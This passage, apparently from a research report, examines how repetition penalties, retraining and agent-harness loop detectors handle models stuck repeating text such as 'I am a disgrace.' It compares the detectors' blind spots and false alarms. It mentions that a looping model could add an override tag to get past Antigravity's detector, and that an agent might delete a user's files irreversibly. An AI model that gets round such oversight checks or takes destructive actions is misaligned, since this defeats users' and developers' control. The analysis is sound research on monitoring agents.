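DRY's effect on a sentence that repeats exactly depends on whether the copies are on the same line. Newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks are sequence breakers. DRY never penalises a token that contains one, and a match can't extend back past one. The breakers protect text that has to repeat, such as the speakers' names in a dialogue.

Suppose "I am a disgrace." splits into five tokens, with no matching text before it. The match grows with each copy if the sentence repeats on one line, but starts over at every line break if each copy is on its own line.

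| Next token | One line, second copy | One line, third copy | Separate lines, every later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| am | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| a | 0.8 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| disgrace | 1.4 | 23.0 | 1.4 |
| . | 2.45 | 40.2 | 2.45 |

On one line, the penalty divides the odds of "disgrace" in the third copy by about ten billion. By the start of the fourth copy, the penalty on "I" is 70. The loop would almost certainly end around that point, far short of 86 copies.

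When the repeated sentences are on separate lines, the penalty never exceeds 2.45. Under top-p 0.9, a lock is therefore guaranteed once every token has log-odds of about 4.7, or a probability of 99.1 percent. DRY puts no penalty on "I" at the start of a new sentence, which is the natural place to write something else.

These numbers depend on the tokeniser. Some tokenisers merge a full stop and a line break into one token, which then counts as a breaker. That leaves four tokens between breaks, so the maximum penalty is 1.4 and the loop is guaranteed to lock at log-odds of 3.6 or more. If the tokeniser instead splits "disgrace" in two, there are six tokens between breaks, the maximum penalty is 4.3, and the loop is guaranteed to lock at log-odds of 6.5 or more.

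Chen and Wang measured this blind spot by inserting a colon at regular intervals into 40 sentences per model. They then counted how many of the items that locked under top-p alone stayed locked with DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.2% |
| 12 or 24 | 0% |

DRY unlocked every item when the inserted characters were semicolons, which are not breakers. The same limit appeared when six models wrote freely. All 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers. Some may be loops that DRY diverted, because loops with five or fewer tokens between breakers became more common, from 70 to 83 in one set of runs.

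In Chen and Wang's tests, removing the breakers eliminated loops in both models they tried but damaged formatting. The share of valid JSON records fell from 31 to 18 percent for Qwen3 4B and from 27 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Their own fix keeps the breakers but adds a penalty that ignores them. For each possible next token, it counts how many times that token has already followed the same 24 tokens earlier in the text. The penalty is 0.8 when the count reaches two, and it triples with each further match. If each line of "I am a disgrace." takes six tokens including the line break, 24 tokens cover four copies. The penalty then starts after six copies, passes 20 after nine, and passes 60 after ten.

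They tested the repair on 1,800 requests for structured output, spread over five models.

| Sampler | Answers with a loop | Loops that ran to the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count term | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Self-reproach is usually written as prose, where breakers are less common than in JSON or tables. In Chen and Wang's prose tests, DRY removed all of Llama 3.1 8B's loops. But a model that puts each "I am a disgrace." on its own line is producing text with frequent breakers, which DRY handles worst.

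### Benefits and side effects

In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), Weidmann, Roush and colleagues report the largest test of DRY, a method Weidmann had introduced two years earlier. They generated 16,566 texts with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted how often a new token extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens.

| Method | Share of tokens that continued a repeat |
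|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.4% |
| Presence | 11.2% |
| Frequency | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Blocking repeated four-token sequences | 4.3% |

DRY cut repeated continuations by 47 percent. Random changes to the scores at the same rate left the figure at 12.1 percent, so the reduction came from matching earlier text. When people compared pairs of answers, they judged the one with DRY better at avoiding loops in 48 percent of cases and the one without it better in 7 percent. But the texts had at most 256 tokens, whereas Gemini's identical sentences alone take up about 430. The measure also counts every continuation of a short repeat, and most of these would never become a long loop.

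The two DRY studies report different results for how much the method reduces performance. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH-500 is a set of harder ones. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Correct without penalty | With DRY | With the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
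| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (Weidmann and colleagues) | GSM8K | 92.1% | −0.1 | Not tested |

Maths solutions reuse the same expressions, and DRY starts penalising a repeat at its third token. In one answer, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Many other answers ran out of space. The 70-billion-parameter model may be more robust because it favours the correct token more strongly and was solving only the easier problems. Its software also looked back over 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096. When Chen and Wang used the shorter window, Qwen recovered 5 points on MATH-500 but remained 9.2 points below its score without DRY.

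Other penalties also have drawbacks. On the same 70-billion-parameter model, Weidmann and colleagues found that the multiplicative penalty lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.7 points and n-gram blocking lowered it by 10.9. The full-text frequency penalty guarantees an exit from the loop, but it made long structured answers less complete. Even at a strength of 0.1, it reduced the share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B delivered from 66 to 43 percent.

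For a coding agent, damage to code matters most. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B 30 times for a long program in Rust. With no penalty, and with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, none of the programs showed signs of corruption. At 1.30, at least 20 of the 30 contained invented commands or broken syntax. The program needed the command "writeln!" many times, so the penalty lowered its score, and the model wrote "writable!", which doesn't exist. The penalty also damaged ordinary sentences, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The larger 31B model wrote sound code at all three settings. The test used only one prompt.

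Gemini's meltdowns mostly happened during coding, so a strong penalty could make them worse. If the penalty corrupted the agent's fix, another test would fail, and failure seems to bring on the self-reproach. Software could avoid this by applying the penalty only to comments and reports, but it would then have to separate prose from code while the model is still writing.

### What a penalty leaves behind

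A well-chosen penalty would probably have ended Gemini's run of identical sentences after a few copies. That would not have stopped the meltdown, because the session had been full of self-reproach long before the repetition began.

The best evidence on what happens after a loop is blocked comes from the Gemma 4 models that got stuck on factual lists. In long tests of the unedited 31B model, a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 cut verbatim loops from 24 to 4 in 48 answers. But collapsed lists rose from 2 to 9 and endless self-correction from 6 to 17, so the penalty mostly changed how the model failed, and only two more answers finished. With the 26B model, finished answers rose from 14 to 29 of 48. Breaking a loop can therefore help a model finish, but it doesn't do so reliably.

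Chen and Wang also checked whether loops came back in slightly different words. Some did, but others disappeared. When they added the count term to DRY for Qwen3 4B, the share of answers that had no verbatim loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9 to 12.2 percent. The share with either kind of repetition fell from 21.1 to 14.4 percent.

A model can avoid an exact match with a tiny change. In one test, Chen and Wang asked models to copy a fixed note into every record of a table. With DRY on, later copies contained extra spaces, which made them different sequences of tokens. Adding a space to "I am a disgrace", or changing it to "I am a failure", would not make the output any better for a user. Weidmann and colleagues themselves say that DRY addresses exact loops and not repetition of meaning.

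A penalty also doesn't resolve the impasse, because making an apology less likely doesn't help the model work out which of several repairs will fix the bug. The tendency to respond to failure with self-reproach comes from training, and the penalty can act only after the first insult is in the text. Even then, it has little effect if the insults keep changing, as they did in Gemini's file-merging session.

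The claim that a penalty alone would stop a meltdown is therefore plausible only for the verbatim stage. These three studies don't test it on a real meltdown, since their prompts asked for text such as lists, dialogue, records, stories and maths solutions. Researchers could run a suitable test on Gemma 3 by saving its context after several rejections, then generating many continuations with no penalty, with DRY and with the count term alone. They would need to count both identical sentences and self-reproachful sentences in any wording, and record whether the model returned to the task. If the penalty removed the identical sentences but left the number of self-reproachful ones unchanged, it would have varied the wording of the meltdown without shortening it.

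### Training a model not to loop

Developers can also train a model to repeat itself less, which avoids changing its scores while it writes. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a cost for unwanted tokens to the ordinary training loss. If the model gives an unwanted token a probability p, the extra loss is

−ln(1 − p)

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 10 percent, and 2.3 when the probability is 90 percent. The unwanted tokens can be those already in the context, except the correct next token. Another version applies the loss to phrases that the model repeats in its own output.

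DITTO, which Xu and colleagues proposed alongside their measurements of self-reinforcement, targets the loop itself. It trains the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence, teaching it to give each token a fixed fraction of the probability it had in the previous copy. If the fraction is one half, a token at 80 percent should fall to 40, 20 and 10 percent over the next three copies. The trained model should become less likely to continue a loop as it repeats, the reverse of the usual pattern.

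Antidoom, from the company Liquid AI, finds loops in the model's own answers, builds pairs of alternatives at the point where each loop begins, and trains the model to prefer the alternative that doesn't lead into the loop. This is closer to prevention than DITTO, which teaches the model how to behave once a sentence has already repeated. But all three methods target repetition whatever the words mean, while the preference training that made Gemma 3's answers calmer discouraged self-reproach whether or not it was repetitive.

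Lazaridis and colleagues independently tested Antidoom's method on Qwen3.5 4B, with about 20,000 pairs. Before training, 181 of 400 test answers contained a loop, according to Antidoom's own detector. When training was stopped early, none did, and scores on seven general tests held up. But training on the full set of pairs left 26 loops and cut accuracy on GSM8K from 88 to 15 percent.

The method did not work on every model. Gemma 4 E4B yielded only about 2,000 pairs, and training on them removed four loops and created four new ones, leaving the total at 18 in 96 answers.

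Even the successful version often failed to finish its answer. Of the 181 Qwen answers that had looped before training, 68 now ended on their own and 113 still ran to the token limit. In some of those 113, the model may have been making progress when it reached the limit, while in others it may have kept correcting itself in new words.

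## What happens when the agent software detects the loop?

Neither penalizing repetition nor retraining the model guarantees that a stuck agent will stop repeating itself, so the harness may have to end the loop. It can do this because it has access to whole tool calls and their results, and can change the context before the model's next turn.

An undetected loop can be expensive. The developer-forum post *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes a model that kept calling the same tool, in some cases for 37 hours, and a day when 83 requests cost more than £400. A few minutes later, the same prompt finished within seconds. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no firm limit, such as a planner that calls the model repeatedly until it gets an answer it can parse. Those are faults in the programs, so the count doesn't show how often models get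 stuck.

### How harnesses recognise a loop

OpenHands is an open-source platform for coding agents. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists five patterns that it looks for in everything since the user's last message:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 times |
| Same action with an error each time | 3 times |
| Messages in a row without user input or progress | 3 messages |
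| Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles |
| Context-window errors | Repeated (no number given) |

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. Two actions count as the same only if the tool, its arguments and the accompanying "thought" all match.

*Tool-loop detection*, from another agent program called OpenClaw, describes a simpler rule. At the third identical call in a row, the harness runs the call but adds a note telling the model to change its approach. At the 20th, it refuses the call and ends the turn. Any different call resets the count. The rule counts identical calls whatever they return, but excludes tools that are meant to be called repeatedly, such as one that waits for a process to finish.

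*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that compares each call with the last 20 and catches loops within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their existing step limits were too coarse to catch this.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, also checks text. According to code comments (Google, 2025), its detector looks for the same fixed-size chunk of text recurring many times at short distances, but skips code blocks, where repetition is normal. The detector also counts repeated tool calls and periodically asks a language model whether the conversation is stuck. According to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of a separate agent program modelled on Gemini CLI, Gemini CLI responds to repeated calls with a message to "take a step back" and stops the run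 only if it detects a loop again. The same file includes the unsupported claim that two rival agents, Claude Code and Codex, have no loop detection.

### One trajectory, four detectors

An invented coding session shows how much the rules differ. The agent first tries four times to open a missing file and writes a different self-critical comment each time. It then alternates between listing the folder and opening the missing file, three times each. After finding the right file, it makes three different edits and runs the same test after each one. Finally, it writes a report containing "I am a disgrace." 86 times on one line. The table uses an assumed threshold of five identical calls in a row for Gemini CLI and leaves out the judging model.

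| Stage | OpenHands | OpenClaw | Terminal agent | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same failed call four times | Missed | Note at the third call | Caught | Missed |
| Two calls in alternation | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Different edits, same test | No alarm | No alarm | Possible false alarm | No alarm |
| 86 identical sentences | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

If the comments in the first stage had been identical, OpenHands would have detected the loop at the third error. A detector that compares comments as well as calls can therefore miss an action loop when the model words its self-reproach differently each time. The terminal agent's rule detects the alternation but may also flag the repeated test, which is normal in debugging.

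Only Gemini CLI detects the repetition in the final report, because the other three rules count calls or whole messages. Suppose it compares 50-character chunks, advances one character at a time, and reports a loop at the tenth match. "I am a disgrace." takes 17 characters with its space, so the tenth match is complete after 9 × 17 + 50 = 203 characters, in the 12th copy. The judging model might detect the alternation or the reworded self-reproach, but it runs only at the start of a turn, so it can't interrupt a long report.

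### Warning the model or removing the text

In the survival product that Chen and Wang used, the chance of each further copy rises with the number already in the context. The agent software can therefore make another repeat less likely by deleting copies once it detects a loop.

In the earlier example, the loop's chance of ending shrinks from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, so a loop with k copies has a k/(k+1) chance of never ending. After 20 copies, that chance is 95 percent. If the harness deletes all but one copy, it drops to 50 percent.

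A warning leaves all 20 copies of the repeated text in the context. It may make the model less likely to begin another copy, because the latest text is now different. But if the model does write the first few words again, the induction heads can still match them to every earlier copy. A warning that quotes the repeated text adds another copy.

The tool-call tests in *Feedback That Backfires* support this, since replacing the failed call with a description worked far better than adding an instruction not to repeat it. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, lowering the log-probability by 18.6 compared with 16.4. The benefit therefore came from removing the call's text rather than from explaining the error.

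Even with the repeated text removed, though, the model still worked out the same wrong call from the task and the tool descriptions. When the study combined the description with a ban on repeating failed calls, the ban still had to intervene at about half as many steps as with the full record. Deleting all trace of the failure had produced even more loops than keeping the full record, so a harness should leave some record of the failure but not the repeated text.

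Restarting from a summary removes more of the history, but the summary can preserve the plan that led to the loop. An older version of OpenClaw guarded against this by aborting the run if the agent repeated the same call and got the same result after the harness had shortened its history. Starting a new conversation removes the entire history, including useful work. This workaround was suggested in a forum thread about Google's Antigravity coding tool, *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover*.

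The agent software can also block the repeated call, but OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call forever if the software never stops the run. By default, OpenRouter records the second identical call, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth. Developers can also set it to give the next turn to a stronger model.

### What the responses achieve

*Stop Going in Circles* has the best measurements of blocking and handover. Its default agent, Jev, is a fast decision model that picks from a list of permitted actions and writes no text. When Jev was about to take the same action in the same state for the third time, the harness either blocked that action, so Jev had to choose another, or handed the next two actions to a language model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last two rows are averages over seven language models.

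| Response to a loop | Household tasks | Finding items with a map | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 39.0 | 54.0 |
| Take Jev's next-best action | 88.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Ask Jev again without the repeated action | 82.8 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Language model takes two actions | 98.6 | 99.1 | 84.1 |
| Language model used throughout | 98.8 | 99.7 | 94.3 |

On the map tasks, the two blocking methods cut repeats beyond the threshold from 5,462 to about 40. Handing the task over to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash left 282 of these repeats but solved 35 more of the 100 tasks, so preventing repetition is evidently not enough to get an agent unstuck.

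The timing of the handover probably mattered too. On the map tasks, the success rate was 99 percent when a loop triggered the handover to GLM-5.3, but 74 percent when GLM-5.3 took over at random moments for about the same total number of actions. Part of the difference may come from the length of each takeover, because the random ones lasted only one action. Handing over only at loops reduced average cost by 31 to 71 percent, depending on the tasks, compared with using a language model throughout.

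Detecting a loop can't undo an irreversible mistake the agent has already made. In the cooking games, GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games by itself but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. In the other 17, Jev had made an irreversible mistake. A loop detector would also act too late if a coding agent deleted the user's files before it started repeating itself.

These results may not apply to meltdowns, because Jev can't write self-reproach for the next model to read. When Soligo and colleagues had several models continue a distressed reply, none consistently recovered. A handover during a meltdown might therefore work only if the harness also removed the self-reproach from the history.

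There is less evidence on warnings. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing analyses with open models, tells a looping model to stop and write a summary. The system sent this message 14 times in six sessions, and it ended the loop 12 times. The study didn't compare these sessions with real ones that got no message. Its controlled test used a simulated model programmed to loop until the message arrived, so the test couldn't show how a real model would respond.

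### When the detector is wrong

Users of Cursor, the code editor from the July case, have reported false alarms. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, the detector cut off an internet address written in binary because it contained a long run of zeros. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, the detector interrupted an agent that was retrying a button it hadn't been able to reach, then interrupted the agent again after the user resumed it. In *How to disable loop detection?*, the user had asked the agent to play a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which repeating a move can be sensible. A reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledged that detection can also go wrong during long tasks with many changes.

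These complaints don't include a false-alarm rate, but the Jev experiments provide a rough one. Jev completed 14 of 44 looping household tasks (32 percent) without help, but only 3 of 64 looping map tasks (5 percent), and an alarm would have been unnecessary in those cases. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Handing over two actions wastes little, while stopping the run would have turned all 14 household successes into failures.

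Some products let the user or the model overrule the detector. Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog* describes a dialog that lets the user turn off detection for the session. An Antigravity error message in the forum post *Antigravity is down again* tells the model that its output is "flagged for looping content" and that it can add a tag if the repetition was intentional. A model stuck in a loop could presumably add the tag and keep repeating itself.

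### Does detection reduce self-reproach?

A detector can't prevent the first self-reproachful sentence, because it acts only after something has repeated. In the July session, a text detector might have cut the 86 sentences to about a dozen. The earlier comments accompanied more than 20 different repair attempts, which an exact-match rule probably wouldn't have stopped.

A message that helps the agent find another approach could reduce self-reproach by preventing further failures. But telling the model that it is looping also tells it that it has failed again. Rejection made Gemma more self-reproachful even when its earlier replies were hidden, while "Continue" had almost no effect. A neutral instruction, such as "List the files you changed and end your turn", may therefore be safer than a message that mentions the loop.

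Recognising the loop may not help the model either. Gemma 4 wrote "I am looping" and kept looping, and in the AI Village episode Gemini came to reproach itself for the loop.

None of these detector studies measured self-reproach, so it is unknown whether a loop warning raises or lowers it. An experiment would have to save the context when the detector finds a loop, then compare an accusing message, a neutral message and no message, each with and without the repeated text. It should count self-reproach over several later replies, because cutting off the current reply lowers the count regardless of the message.

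### What a stopped transcript can't show

Stopping a loop also prevents anyone from seeing how it would have continued. If the agent software cuts off every loop at the 12th copy, the logs can't show whether a loop would have ended at the 15th, locked, or given way to something more extreme. Some loops would have locked only after the cut-off, since the slowest model that Chen and Wang tested needed dozens of copies to lock.

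Researchers can still use such a transcript if they record that the loop lasted at least 12 copies. Treating the cut-off as a natural ending would make loops look much easier to escape than they are.

Detectors also affect what the public sees. Gemini wrote all 86 sentences in Cursor in July 2025. In late October 2025 or later, Cursor ended the session of the user who was playing ARC-AGI-3 with the error "Unrecoverable agent model looping detected". If the newer software stops such runs early, transcripts like the July one will become rarer even if Gemini is as prone to self-reproach as before. To find out whether the model has changed, developers would have to continue the saved contexts with the detector switched off.
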